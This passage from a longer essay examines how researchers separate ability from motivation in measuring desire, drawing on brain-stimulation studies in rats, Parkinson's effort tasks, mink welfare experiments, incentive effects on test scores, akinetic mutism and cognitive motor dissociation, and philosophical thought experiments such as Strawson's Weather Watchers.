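An experimenter who varied only the strength of the stimulation would see the same change with all three drugs. Also varying how much work each reward requires shows that the first drug works differently. When each pulse counts double, the rat needs fewer pulses to get a given reward, but the best reward available is no better than before, so the rat won't work more for it.

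Hernandez and colleagues gave cocaine to seven rats. Under the drug, all seven would work longer for stimulation, about 2.4 times as long on average. The number of pulses they needed fell by only about 17% on average, and in three of the rats the experimenters couldn't distinguish the fall from chance. Earlier researchers had seen cocaine move the curve and concluded that it made the brain's reward system more sensitive to stimulation. They seem to have been mostly wrong, because a change in how long a rat will work also moves the curve when the required work time stays fixed. In one rat, raising the required time from 4 to 10 seconds cancelled cocaine's effect on the curve.

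The method can't separate the last two rows of the table, because a rat that finds the stimulation more rewarding and a rat that finds the lever less tiring will both work more for the stimulation, and by the same amount at every strength. The fishing puzzle has the same problem, but with a product instead of a ratio. Hernandez and colleagues accept this limit, and suggest that someone who found the right brain circuit could measure the intensity of the reward directly.

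Cocaine might also have made other activities in the cage, such as grooming, less appealing. *The effect of probability discounting on reward seeking* explains that a change in the value of other activities also changes how much a rat will work for the reward. Hernandez and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because higher doses in pilot tests increased that amount of work tenfold or more, and there is a limit to how much less appealing grooming can become.

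The model makes testable predictions. One is that lengthening each burst should reduce the number of pulses per second the rat needs without changing how much work it will do for the strongest reward. *Validation and extension of the reward-mountain model* (Breton, Mullett and colleagues, 2013) reports that earlier work supported both parts of this prediction, and tests it again with improved methods.

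*Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage in the final common path for the evaluation and pursuit of brain stimulation reward* reports a different pattern for another drug that acts on dopamine, a chemical messenger that cocaine also affects. The drug changed both the pulses and the price in all seven rats tested. Rats with a large change in one didn't tend to have a large change in the other, so the drug probably had two separate effects. A single curve for each rat would have shown only the combined effect.

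### Free food and better food

The psychologist John Salamone and his colleagues used ordinary food to study a similar question about dopamine. In their experiments, a hungry rat could press a lever several times for a pellet it liked or eat plain chow lying in the cage. Most rats spent their time pressing. When the experimenters blocked or depleted dopamine, the rats pressed much less and ate more chow.

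A rat that eats more chow hasn't lost its appetite, and it can still move well enough to feed itself. But pressing a lever repeatedly is harder than chewing, so these rats may have been unable to keep it up. Another of the group's experiments helps to rule this out. In a T-shaped maze, one arm had more food behind a barrier, and the other had less food and no barrier. Rats with depleted dopamine mostly chose the arm without the barrier. But when that arm was empty, they climbed the barrier to get the food, although slowly.

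Only the alternative changed, and the barrier stayed the same height, so the rats must have been able to climb it when they went for the easy food. This is much better evidence of ability than getting them to climb for a large reward would have been, because the experimenters didn't have to make the food behind the barrier more attractive.

It still doesn't show why the rats preferred the easy arm. Climbing may have felt like more effort than before, or the rats may have cared less about the extra food. Either would change their choice between the two arms, but a hungry rat would still have good reason to climb when there was nothing else to eat.

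### Unwilling or unable to squeeze?

People with Parkinson's disease lose neurons that produce dopamine. Many of them move slowly, which doctors call *bradykinesia*, and many also have *apathy*, a loss of motivation. A patient who no longer goes out to the garden might have either or both.

Le Bouc, Rigoux and colleagues (2016), in *Computational dissection of dopamine motor and motivational functions in humans*, tested 24 patients with and without their dopamine medication. In one task, the patients squeezed a grip and their pay was the force multiplied by the money at stake. In the other, they chose between a small reward for a light squeeze and a larger reward for a harder one.

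The first task allows two separate measurements, as these invented patients show:

| | Peak force for a small stake | Peak force for a large stake | Time to reach the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karl | 40 | 70 | Short |
| Eva | 40 | 70 | Long |
| Jan | 40 | 50 | Short |

Extra money increases Eva's force as much as it does Karl's, but her force builds up slowly, so her problem seems to be with movement. Jan squeezes as quickly as Karl but makes little extra effort for extra money, which looks like a problem with motivation.

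Without medication, Le Bouc's patients were less willing to exert force for a given reward, and they produced force more slowly whatever the reward was. The researchers fitted a model with one number for sensitivity to reward and another for how fast muscles become active. The medication's effect on reward sensitivity predicted its effect on apathy, and its effect on muscle activation speed predicted its effect on movement problems. Doctors had assessed the apathy and the movement problems separately, so this is some evidence that the two numbers measure different things.

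But does a low first number mean that a patient cares less about money, or that squeezing is harder for her? In a very simple model, someone who squeezes with force $F$ for a stake $R$ gets a benefit of $kRF$, where $k$ is her sensitivity to reward, and pays an effort cost of $cF^2$. Her best choice is

$$F = \frac{kR}{2c}$$

The force would halve if she cared half as much about the money, which would halve $k$, or if effort cost her twice as much, which would double $c$. Le Bouc's model is richer and also uses the speed of the squeeze, but it can separate these two causes only by assuming something about how the cost of effort grows.

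The choice task has a similar weakness. Experimenters usually set the effort levels as shares of each person's strongest squeeze, so that strong and weak people face equally hard offers. In *Dopamine enhances willingness to exert effort for reward in Parkinson's disease*, by Chong, Bonnelle and colleagues (2015), each patient accepted or refused such offers, and the researchers looked for the effort at which the patient accepted half the time. This scaling works if people squeeze as hard as they can at the start. An apathetic man who squeezes feebly when asked for his maximum will get easy offers. He may accept most of them and look more motivated than he is.

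Slowness, too, may partly reflect motivation. *Moving, fast and slow* (Herz and Brown, 2023) discusses an experiment by Pietro Mazzoni and his colleagues in which seven medicated patients had to reach for targets at a required speed. Only trials at the right speed counted, and everyone had to complete twenty of each type. The patients managed it but needed more attempts than healthy people. Mazzoni's group concluded that the patients could move fast but were unconsciously less inclined to spend the energy.

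Herz and Brown doubt that eventually making enough fast movements shows that a patient could have moved fast on any attempt she liked. Suppose a healthy person hits the right speed on 80% of attempts and a patient does so on 40%. To get twenty good trials, the healthy person will need about 25 attempts and the patient about 50. The patient's movements may vary in speed for reasons she can't control, and with enough tries some of them will be fast. The seven patients were also on medication, and unmedicated people with more severe slowness might never have reached the speed.

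Herz and Brown also point out that very slow movements use *more* energy, because the muscles have to work for longer. Patients are slow to relax their grip too, which wastes effort, so it is hard to see this as laziness. They suggest that patients have trouble switching between holding still and moving. (There are stories of immobile patients who run from a burning house, but Herz and Brown say that this is rare, and that most patients never experience it even in wartime.)

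The opposing idea, which Giehl, Tittgemeyer and colleagues (2024) call the motor motivation hypothesis, is that patients may have difficulty making effortful movements because they lack motivation for the effort. *Neurochemical drivers of effort* describes a study that provides some evidence for this. Patients in an early stage of the disease gripped less hard than healthy people, mainly when the reward was small. If they had simply been too weak, the gap should have been widest when the reward was large, because healthy people were squeezing hardest then. So motivation probably explains part of these patients' weaker grip, but this doesn't show that it also explains why their movements are slow.

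### Mink at a heavy door

Animals can't say what they want, so researchers who study their welfare often measure how hard they will work for it. In 2001 Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough reported an experiment on mink from a fur farm. The mink could push open doors to leave their home cage and reach several compartments, including one with a pool to swim in. The experimenters added weights to the doors to make them harder to open.

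This design controls for differences in ability because each mink pushes the same kind of door for every resource. Suppose a strong mink will push up to 1.2 kg for the pool and 0.9 kg for hay, while a weaker one will push up to 0.8 kg and 0.6 kg. Strength may explain why the first mink pushes more than the second, but not why both push more for the pool than for hay.

The pool came first on every measure. The mink spent the most total effort on it and would push the heaviest weight to reach it. Their use of it also fell the least as the weights increased. Economists call this *inelastic* demand, which is typical of things people find hard to do without. Science News' *Consumer survey* reports that the mink pushed 17% more weight in total for the pool than for the next most popular compartment, which held hay. These animals came from a line that had lived in captivity for more than seventy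 generations.

A count of visits would have been misleading. A later review, *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, reports that the mink visited less often but stayed longer as the doors got heavier. For example, a mink that went from ten two-minute visits to four five-minute visits would be choosing the pool 60% less often but spending the same amount of time in it.

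The experimenters then blocked access to some of the compartments and measured the stress hormone cortisol in the animals' urine. It rose by about 50% when the mink had no food and by about 34% when they couldn't get to the pool. The two increases weren't significantly different, though this doesn't prove that the mink minded both losses equally. Blocking compartments such as the one with toys didn't change cortisol levels.

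Cortisol is useful here because it is a very different kind of evidence from pushing doors. The mink's strength and the weight of the doors can't explain why cortisol rose when the pool was out of reach, and stress can't explain why the mink pushed hardest for the pool while it was still available. Both measures suggest that the mink wanted the pool, which is the kind of agreement Campbell and Fiske asked for.

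Cortisol can also rise when an animal is more active. In mink that couldn't reach the pool, the correlation between cortisol and activity was 0.70. But as a group they became significantly more active only when they were short of food, so activity probably isn't the full explanation. A more serious limit is that these mink had got used to a pool and then lost it. Mason and colleagues concluded that fur-farm cages frustrate mink by keeping them from swimming, but a mink that has never seen a pool may not miss one, and this experiment can't show whether it does.

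### Paying people to try harder on tests

School tests are supposed to measure ability, but a bored student can score low on a test she could have passed. Gneezy and colleagues (2019) gave a mathematics test to high-school students in the United States and Shanghai. Just before it started, they told some students that they could earn money for correct answers. These students had no time to study, so any improvement had to come from trying harder during the test.

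The offer substantially raised the American students' scores but had no effect on the Shanghai students' scores. Gneezy and his co-authors estimated that this much extra effort would have moved the United States from 36th to 19th in the 2012 international mathematics rankings. So part of the gap in scores between the two groups may reflect how much students care about a test that doesn't count.

The American result shows that those students could have done better. The Shanghai result is harder to interpret, because the students may already have been doing their best, may have thought the sum was too small to matter, or may have found the remaining questions too hard for extra effort to help. In a laboratory experiment in *Essays in Behavioral Labor and Welfare Economics* (2018), Aleksandr Alekseev found that people put in the most effort on tasks of medium difficulty, and that money raised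 their effort most on those tasks. A reward may therefore fail to change behaviour because the task is too easy or too hard, however much the person wants the money.

Duckworth and colleagues (2011) combined experiments with about 2,000 participants in total and found that rewards raised IQ scores by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, or nearly 10 points. The effect was larger for people who started with low scores. If that is right, a low IQ score may often reflect a lack of interest.

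Critics later noted that some of the largest effects came from the work of a researcher whom American officials had found guilty of misconduct in other studies. Bates and Gignac (2022) ran three new randomised experiments with about 1,200 adults. None produced a statistically significant effect, and their combined estimate was 0.17 standard deviations, or about 2.5 points.

The newer estimate is more trustworthy for healthy adult volunteers like those who took part. Such volunteers are probably quite willing to try already, so money can help them less. The American teenagers in the mathematics experiment hadn't volunteered out of interest in the test. Both results could be correct, because the effect of a reward depends on how hard someone was trying without it.

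All of these experiments depend on the assumption that a reward changes only effort. Money could also make students nervous, and their anxiety might cancel out any extra effort, leaving their scores unchanged.

### How long do people keep checking?

Alekseev also tried to measure ability and motivation separately for each person, without varying the reward. He had 192 students complete 100 rounds of a puzzle, matching symbols to numbers using a key. They received $20 however well they did. They had no time limit, and some of the symbols looked alike, so checking carefully improved accuracy but took longer.

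In his model, a person working on a round builds up useful effort over time. Ability is the speed at which this happens. She stops when more accuracy no longer seems worth more time, so for a given ability, a more motivated person stops later. If she has built up an amount $E$ when she stops, her chance of a correct answer is $1-e^{-E}$. Ignoring random variation, three people might look like this:

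| | Useful effort built up per second | Seconds per round | Total when they stop | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick and careful | 0.125 | 20 | 2.5 | 92% |
| Slow and careful | 0.0625 | 40 | 2.5 | 92% |
| Quick and careless | 0.125 | 10 | 1.25 | 71% |

The first two have the same score, but the second is less able and more motivated, since she was willing to spend twice as long to get it. The third is as able as the first but less motivated. Someone who looked only at the scores would think the first two were equally able and the third was less able than both.

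On this test at least, scores depended more on motivation than on ability. The actual scores had a median of about 92% and a standard deviation of 7 percentage points. Alekseev calculated that the standard deviation would have been 5 points if the students had differed only in motivation, and 3 points if they had differed only in ability. Students with low ability and high motivation had a median score of 93%, slightly above the 91% for those with high ability and low motivation.

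Alekseev's students also filled in a personality questionnaire about, for example, whether they enjoyed complex problems and were motivated to succeed. Their answers were almost unrelated to his estimates of either ability or motivation. He suspects that people exaggerate qualities that others admire, and that the least able and least motivated may exaggerate most.

That is possible, but he is too quick to dismiss the possibility that his motivation estimate applies only to this task. A student who is very ambitious about her career may see no reason to spend another ten seconds checking symbols for a fee she will get anyway. His ability estimate has some independent support, because students who scored high on it also made more consistent choices in a separate task with money. The motivation estimate had no clear link with anything else he measured, so the mismatch could come from either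 the questionnaire or the estimate.

The method also assumes that everyone works equally hard during each second they spend on a round. If the slow and careful student daydreams for half of her 40 seconds, she isn't less able than the first student. Alekseev can estimate motivation only relative to how much a person dislikes the effort, so someone who finds matching symbols unpleasant will get the same low number as someone who doesn't mind it but doesn't care about being right.

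### When a task is equally hard for everyone

People often choose an easy version of a task over a demanding one, and psychologists have concluded from this that people dislike mental effort. But a person may also avoid the demanding version because she expects to get it wrong. If everyone gets the same two versions, the demanding one will be nearly impossible for some people and comfortable for others.

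In *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making*, Randez and Hélie (2024) therefore adjusted the difficulty for each person. In their first experiment, 38 students judged whether two crossed lines were the same length. A computer adjusted the difference in length based on each student's performance until it found an easy version that the student got right about 90% of the time and a hard version they got right about 80% of the time. The students then chose between their own two versions 18 times and played ten rounds after each choice.

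They repeated this with two other tasks: pressing a key as a moving square reached its target, and repeating a sequence of squares from memory. They counted anyone who chose the hard version four times or fewer as avoiding it, and anyone who chose it 14 times or more as seeking it.

| Task | Average accuracy, easy and hard | Avoided the hard version | No clear preference | Sought the hard version |
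|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing lines | 94% and 84% | 9 | 26 | 3 |
| Catching squares | 80% and 57% | 2 | 30 | 6 |
| Remembering sequences | 91% and 66% | 14 | 17 | 9 |

If the students had chosen by tossing a coin, we would expect fewer than one avoider and fewer than one seeker in each experiment. So some students had real preferences, in both directions, which is hard to reconcile with a general dislike of effort. When a person avoids a hard task in an experiment that doesn't adjust the difficulty, we can't assume that she is doing so to save effort.

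Adjusting the difficulty makes the task about equally hard for different people, but it doesn't make a person's two options equally rewarding. Each correct answer in the line task earned a point, and before each set of rounds the students saw their last score for that version. Over ten rounds, a student would earn an average of 9.4 points on the easy version, at 94% accuracy, and 8.4 on the hard version, at 84%. Some of the nine avoiders may not have minded hard work and just wanted the extra point. An experimenter could make the expected scores equal by awarding about 1.12 points for each correct answer on the hard version.

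Ability was still related to choice in all three experiments, where students who were more accurate on the hard version tended to choose it more often. The correlations were 0.20, 0.27 and 0.28. Randez and Hélie report that none was statistically significant, but the samples were small. Averaged across all 116 students, the correlation is about 0.25, and one at least that far from zero would occur by chance only about once in a hundred times if there were no connection. Students may have preferred the hard version when they were good at it, or those who chose it more often may have improved with practice.

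The host could use the same idea with Anna by putting the tea in a jar with an equally stiff lid. The two jars would then hurt her fingers about equally to open, so if she chose coffee more often than tea, that would be good evidence that she liked coffee more. If she opened neither, he could loosen both lids by the same amount and offer her the choice again.

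## Can someone who cannot act still want something?

Loosening the lid helps the host only if Anna can open the jar when it is loose enough. Suppose instead that she is completely paralysed and can't speak. Her choice frequency counts only mornings when she could have taken coffee. There are none, so the frequency is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. An observer who records 0% is treating her as if she had turned coffee down every day.

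Most people would say that Anna could still want coffee. But if wanting something just means being inclined to act to get it, we need to explain how she could want coffee when she cannot act.

### The weather watchers

In *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson imagines creatures he calls the Weather Watchers. They live rooted to the ground and care a great deal about the local weather. They have sensations, beliefs and emotions, and they hope for sunshine. But their bodies have no means of producing behaviour. They can't even choose what to think about, because thoughts and images just come to them. They don't believe they can change the weather.

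Strawson's target is the view that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Since that is meant to be a definition, one possible counterexample is enough to refute it, and the creatures needn't exist. (They are no threat to someone who claims only that *human* desires dispose people to act.) But for the example to work, all of the following must be true:

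- Creatures like this are possible.
- What they feel about sunshine really is a desire.
- They have no disposition to act, which is more than being unable to carry out a disposition they have.

The last condition is the hardest to establish. Mele's man had ordinary dispositions to act until lightning left him unable to attempt anything, whereas the Weather Watchers have never been able to do anything.

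### Would they act if they could?

A defender of the definition can reply that the Weather Watchers *would* act to bring sunshine if they could. They may have this disposition without ever acting on it, just as sugar is soluble even if it never dissolves.

This is a good reply for paralysed people. In *Whimsical Desires*, Milligan (2007) accepts it in their case, though he sides with Strawson overall. He points out that a paralysed person is still an agent, and that paralysis is frustrating partly because the person has dispositions that don't lead to actions.

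Strawson blocks the reply for the Weather Watchers by ruling that the conditions that trigger a thing's disposition can't include turning that thing into an agent. The example of Milligan shows why we need this rule. He is disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*. A pile of the chemicals that make up his body would applaud too, if someone first arranged them into him, but it would be silly to say the pile is disposed to applaud.

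The comparison isn't quite fair, because a pile of chemicals has no mind and a Weather Watcher does. Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker, in a chapter of Lauria and Deonna's *The Nature of Desire* (2017), make use of this difference. They imagine Wendy, a Weather Watcher who longs for snow and dislikes rain, and compare two claims about her:

- If Wendy could make herself imagine things, and thought that imagining snow would help to bring snow, she would imagine snow.
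- If Wendy could make herself imagine things, and thought that imagining rain would help to bring rain, she would imagine rain.

The first seems true and the second false. On the standard theory of "if" sentences, both are true, because the theory counts every sentence with an impossible "if" clause as true, and Wendy can't possibly make herself imagine anything. Döring and Eker reject that part of the theory and conclude that Wendy is disposed to act in some ways and not others, although she can never show it.

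They are probably right that the two claims differ. But our only reason for being confident that Wendy would picture snow is that the story tells us she wants it. To give her the power to act, someone would have to add a connection between her wants and what she does, and the story doesn't specify one. She would picture snow if the connection were sensible, but rain if it were reversed, like the backwards planner that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. A paralysed woman is different because she already has such a connection, and her paralysis only stops it from having any effect.

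Döring and Eker could answer that a reversed connection wouldn't make Wendy an agent, since acting intentionally just means doing things because one wants their results. That answer seems fair, but it means we have to know what Wendy wants before we can tell what she is disposed to do, so we can't use the disposition to find out what she wants.

### When no action would help

Some desires are a problem for the definition even in people who can act. Timothy Schroeder imagines a mathematician in ancient Greece who badly wants π to be irrational, meaning that no fraction of whole numbers equals it. π is irrational, but he doesn't know that. He knows that nothing he does could make it so.

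Döring and Eker reply that he would still act if he came to believe that acting would help. If someone convinced him that standing on one leg makes π irrational, he would presumably do it. The belief would be false, but people often act on false beliefs.

Milligan thinks this makes dispositions too easy to have. Gandhi would have tried to murder people if he had come to believe that murdering them was desirable and that the time was right, yet he had no disposition to murder. Milligan therefore proposes that a trigger can't include a change in what someone thinks is desirable, or in which acts she thinks would bring about what she wants. On his view, the mathematician is at most disposed to *become* disposed to stand on one leg. (Some commentators, Michael Smith among them, have thought this distinction a quibble.)

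The rule about what is desirable seems right, since it explains the Gandhi case, but the rule about which acts would work seems too strict. Suppose a man has lost his keys. His wife tells him they are in the car, and he goes there. It is natural to say he was disposed all along to go wherever he learned they were. On Milligan's rule, he had no disposition to go to the car until she spoke. Ordinary desires constantly depend on new information like this, so a defender of the definition has good reason to reject this rule.

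Milligan uses an example of two close friends to answer a further doubt, whether anyone seriously wants a theorem to be true. One friend has written a paper arguing that a strange substance on a distant planet is water. The other has no interest in the planet, but he wants his friend to be right, so once he understands the paper he must also want the substance to be water. Milligan calls this "borrowed seriousness". The second friend needn't feel frustrated about the planet or spend his evenings staring at the sky, so it is hard to find even an indirect effect of this desire on what he does.

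Other supposed counterexamples to the definition are weaker. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schroeder also describes someone who wants a committee to decide in her favour regardless of what she does. Neil Roughley's *Wanting and Affect* describes a mother who wants her child to apologise without being prompted. The mother can act on her desire by keeping quiet, although acting on such a desire can seem to defeat it. Döring and Eker add that if you wanted the committee to decide without your interference, you would ask your well-connected uncle not to make the phone calls he was planning on your behalf. *Are there passive desires?* (Wall 2009) also argues that such desires are compatible with the definition.

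### Is it only a wish?

Döring and Eker have another reply, that the mathematician and the Weather Watchers don't have desires. Döring and Eker argue that you can't desire something if you are sure that nothing you could do would help bring it about. You can think it would have been good if Mozart had lived into his seventies and written more, and wish that he had, but you can't desire it. A paralysed woman who wants the window open passes this test, because she knows that pushing the window would open it, even though she can't push.

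This may be correct as a point about English, though many people would say that they *want* it to be sunny tomorrow. The point matters less for measurement. Suppose a student is waiting for an exam result and is sure that nothing can change it. On this view, she only wishes that she had passed. If a friend then mentions that the college allows appeals, her wish becomes a desire because she now believes she can affect the result, even if she cares no more about passing than she did a minute earlier.

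Wishes can be very strong, too. Milligan points out that bereaved people want the dead person back while knowing that nothing can be done, and nobody would call that whimsical. Anyone who wants to know how much people care about things can't leave such cases out just because they are called wishes. Döring and Eker don't deny this, and they think that wishes, like desires, come with dispositions to act.

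According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Strawson holds that what makes something a desire is a disposition to feel pleasure or displeasure, rather than a disposition to act. On this view, the Weather Watchers want sun because they would enjoy it.

Roughley agrees with Strawson that wanting isn't a disposition to act, but he uses Strawson's own method to argue against the view that wanting depends on feeling. If we can imagine creatures that want things but can't act, he sees no reason why we can't imagine them without feelings too. His "Disaffected Weather Watchers" neither act nor feel, but they still set standards for the weather and note whether it meets them. He suggests that wanting something is having an attitude one could express as "Let it be the case that ...". Belief is the one capacity these creatures can't lose, because they must have some idea of what it is for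 things to be the case.

Roughley admits that we might not call this "wanting" in the everyday sense. It's also hard to see what would make one want stronger than another if neither moves its owner or feels like anything. One of these creatures might set a standard of sun for the morning and snow for the evening, but it would seem meaningless to say that it wants the sun twice as much.

### Paralysed, or not starting anything?

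The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Strawson's creatures might include real people whose brain injuries have removed their dispositions to act. Two conditions come close to this, and they can look alike to a bedside observer.

People with *locked-in syndrome* are awake and aware but almost completely paralysed, though most can still blink or move their eyes up and down. The French editor Jean-Dominique Bauby plainly wanted to write a book, and he dictated all of it by blinking his left eyelid when an assistant reached the right letter of the alphabet.

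People with *akinetic mutism* are also awake, and their eyes follow people around the room, but they hardly move or speak. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* defines the condition as an inability to start movements or speech voluntarily, although the person is alert and the systems for sensing and moving still work. It also classifies the condition as the most disabling of the "disorders of diminished motivation". The definition describes patients as unable to act, but the classification suggests that they don't want to.

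To tell the conditions apart, clinicians look for signs that the body can move. *Differential Diagnosis and Management of Incomplete Locked-In Syndrome after Traumatic Brain Injury* lists several that they would expect in akinetic mutism:

- Muscle tone and reflexes are usually normal.
- If someone tips the patient off balance, she puts out an arm or straightens up, perhaps after a delay. The brainstem starts these reactions automatically.
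- She may do something habitual without being asked, such as swatting a fly.
- She may answer a ringing phone, which doctors call the *telephone effect*.

The patient in that case report had persistent trouble with protective and balancing reactions and didn't pull away from pain, which counted against akinetic mutism.

The telephone effect shows that a woman who picks up a ringing phone can lift her arm. But the ringing may trigger a habit without her deciding anything, as a pulse does in Sripada's account. The effect can't show whether, at other times, she has no wish to lift her arm or wishes to and is unable to start.

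Some patients recover, and doctors can then ask them what they experienced. *Reversible Akinetic Mutism after Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Haemorrhage* describes two people who recovered quickly after bleeding in the brain. The best-known account is from a woman whom Antonio Damasio and Gary Van Hoesen described in 1983. She had stopped speaking after a stroke damaged the inner surface of a frontal lobe. When she could talk again, she said that her mind had been "empty" and that she had been able to follow conversations but hadn't replied because she had nothing to say.

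If she was right, she had lost the wish to talk along with her speech, and an observer who inferred from her silence that she didn't want to talk would have been correct. But this is one patient's memory of a time when her brain was injured, and people can be mistaken about their own desires. Other akinetic patients may also differ from her. Kurukumbi, Dang and colleagues (2014), in *Unique Presentation of Akinetic Mutism and Coexisting Thyroid Storm Relating to Stroke*, explain that doctors distinguish two main types by where the damage is, and that patients with one type are drowsy.

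Neither condition gives Strawson a clear real-life example. Bauby wanted things and was still disposed to act, as he showed with the one eyelid he could use. Damasio and Van Hoesen's patient seems to have lost both the desire and the disposition to act. A real Weather Watcher would have desires but no disposition to act, and would be very hard to recognise.

### Asking people to imagine tennis

A patient who can't blink might still be able to follow an instruction in her head. In 2006 Adrian Owen and his colleagues tested this with a 23-year-old woman who had been in a vegetative state for five months after a brain injury. Patients in this state are awake at times but show no outward sign of awareness. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* describes how the researchers put her in a brain scanner and asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. The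 two tasks increased blood flow in different regions of her brain, much as they did in healthy volunteers.

Doctors now call this *cognitive motor dissociation*, meaning that a patient follows commands in her mind but not with her body. They look for it with functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood flow, or with EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp and can be done at the bedside. A patient's brain can react to the word "tennis" without her deciding anything, so researchers require a response that lasts. According to *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients*, the first large study found that about 10% of patients in a vegetative state could do the task.

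Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, found a higher rate. They collected results for 353 adults at six centres in several countries. At the bedside, 241 of these patients showed no response to commands, but 60 of the 241, or 25%, responded on fMRI or EEG. The rate depended heavily on how the researchers had tested them:

| Tests used on patients with no visible response to commands | Patients | Responded | Share |
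|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI only | 61 | 11 | 18% |
| EEG only | 101 | 13 | 13% |
| Both | 79 | 36 | 46% |

Patients who took both tests had two chances to pass. But independent chances of 18% and 13% would give only about a 29% chance of passing at least one, so these patients probably differed in other ways as well. The share of responders ranged from 2% at one centre to 45% at another.

People often misreport the headline figure. *Can she hear me?*, an article on what such patients may be experiencing, gives it as up to one in four patients diagnosed as being in a vegetative state. But Bodien's 241 patients included 101 who showed some sign of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. Of the 140 in a coma or a vegetative state, 28 (one in five) responded.

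The study's other 112 patients provide the most useful result for interpreting a failure, because they could follow commands or speak intelligibly at the bedside. Only 43 of them (38%) responded on fMRI or EEG, so the tests missed 69 people who were already known to be able to respond. When the centres had tried out their methods on small groups of healthy volunteers, between 70% and 100% passed.

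Suppose that patients who can follow commands only in their heads pass the tests 38% of the time, as patients who visibly follow commands do, and that nobody passes by accident. Then 60 passes would mean that about 156 of the 241 patients, or 65%, could follow commands. The true number may be very different, because nobody knows whether the two groups are equally good at the tests. But a patient who fails could easily still be able to follow commands.

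Bodien and colleagues suggest several reasons for the misses. The tasks take minutes of concentration, which is probably harder than squeezing a hand once. Patients' alertness also rises and falls, and researchers set strict thresholds to avoid false alarms. The fMRI and EEG results agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict, so the same person could easily pass one test and fail the other.

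The patient may also have heard and understood the instruction but not felt like following it. She might be exhausted or depressed, or her mind might be empty in the way Damasio and Van Hoesen's patient described. As with Heider's "can" and "try", a failure to act doesn't show whether ability or motivation was missing.

A researcher could offer an incentive, such as promising to play the patient's favourite music, but a second failure would be just as hard to interpret. The patient would fail whatever the reward if she couldn't concentrate for more than ten seconds or if she no longer wanted anything.

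The few patients who pass reliably can make choices, so their choice frequency need not be zero divided by zero. In 2010 Martin Monti and his colleagues reported that one patient had answered simple questions about his life by imagining tennis for "yes" and his home for "no", or the reverse. A paralysed guest who could do this could choose between tea and coffee again. Each answer took several minutes of scanning, so asking her how badly she wanted the coffee would be quicker than collecting enough choices to estimate a frequency.

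## How much does the felt strength of a desire tell us?

When a paralysed guest says she wants coffee very badly, she is reporting how her desire feels, which philosophers call its *phenomenology*. This feeling might show that someone cares when behaviour can't, since even a locked-in patient can long for something.

The host could also use Anna's and Ruth's feelings to judge how much each of them wants coffee. Suppose he tells them that the coffee jar has smashed. Anna is disappointed, and Ruth goes on buttering her toast. When he finds another jar in the cupboard, Anna is relieved and Ruth doesn't look up. Neither guest had to open a jar, so the stiff lid can't explain the difference. The obvious explanation is that Anna cares about coffee and Ruth doesn't.

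People sometimes learn what they want from their feelings. Burdman describes someone who tells herself she doesn't much mind about a promotion, then finds out from her joy at getting it how much she wanted it.

Frustration is better evidence of how much someone wanted something when an accident causes it than when another person does. If the host forbids coffee, Ruth may be annoyed even though she would never have drunk any, because she dislikes being told what to do.

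### Strong desires that people barely feel

On the *phenomenological account* of desire strength, a desire is as strong as it feels. This fits hunger, thirst and sexual desire, which are typical desires and can feel more or less urgent. It fits other cases badly. A man who crosses the road to buy groceries wants to cross the road, but it probably doesn't feel like anything to want that. (The account also differs from Reid's test of felt effort, which concerns how hard it is to resist a motive.)

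Burdman's main objection is that the desire felt most intensely needn't be the strongest. He adapts an example from Mele in which a psychiatrist is attracted to a patient. She thinks acting on the attraction would be wrong and could harm her career. The attraction may be the most intense thing she feels, even though her desires to do right and to keep her career are stronger.

This example is less damaging to the phenomenological account than it looks. We presumably judge that her career matters more to her because she will act to protect it, or because she values it more. Either way, we have already measured the strength of the desire by something other than how it feels, and a defender of the account could insist that the attraction is her stronger desire and that she resists it.

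Burdman's example of a parent is harder to answer. Seeing his daughter again is one of the things he wants most, but he is confident that he will, so he hardly feels the desire while he works on a paper. If he came to believe that he might never see her again, he would be desperate and unable to think about anything else. It seems that his beliefs would have changed, but not how much he wants to see her. Someone who defends felt strength as a measure could say that the desire would grow, but then a mother who feels hungry while her son is safely at school would want her lunch more than she wants him home.

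Feelings also depend on what people are used to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a parent may feel terrible at the thought of a dog biting her child and much calmer at the thought of chickenpox, even if she thinks they would do about equal harm. She expects chickenpox as an ordinary part of childhood.

Burdman's remaining example is an experiment in which smokers reported more craving when they believed they could have a cigarette soon (Juliano and Brandon 1998). He takes this to show that the prospect of a cigarette makes the desire more pressing without making it stronger.

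Several other experiments have found the same effect, but some have not. *The Effects of Smoking Availability and Environmental Smoking Cues on Smoking Motivation* describes an experiment in which smokers expected to wait 20 minutes, three hours or 24 hours to smoke. The expected wait had no overall effect on the urge they reported, though those facing 24 hours had worse withdrawal symptoms and lower moods. In *The cue availability paradigm*, Carter also concluded that earlier studies had found no consistent effect of availability on people's reactions to drug-related sights.

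Even where the effect appears, the ratings don't show that the underlying desire stayed the same. The prospect of a cigarette may really increase smokers' desire for it, as the smell of frying onions can make people hungrier. Craving questionnaires also often let people decide what counts as a "strong" craving. Burdman suspects that people mostly rate how intense the craving feels, and notes that addicted people's ratings rarely come near the top of the scale.

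Another version of the account measures a desire by how pleased someone would be to satisfy it, or how upset she would be to learn that she won't. Burdman replies that expectations affect this as well, since a man who was certain of his promotion may feel little when it comes. He adds that a depressed friend may be unable to feel any joy at your promotion but still want you to do well.

### Valuing something and being moved by it

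Perhaps strength depends instead on how highly someone values what she wants. On one version of this *valuational account*, to desire something is partly to believe that it is good, and a stronger belief means a stronger desire. But strength of belief may not be the right kind of strength, because someone can be completely certain that a biscuit would be only slightly nice. Burdman objects that babies and animals want things without having such beliefs, and that people can want what they think is bad. For example, a depressed man who considers himself worthless may strongly want bad things to happen to him.

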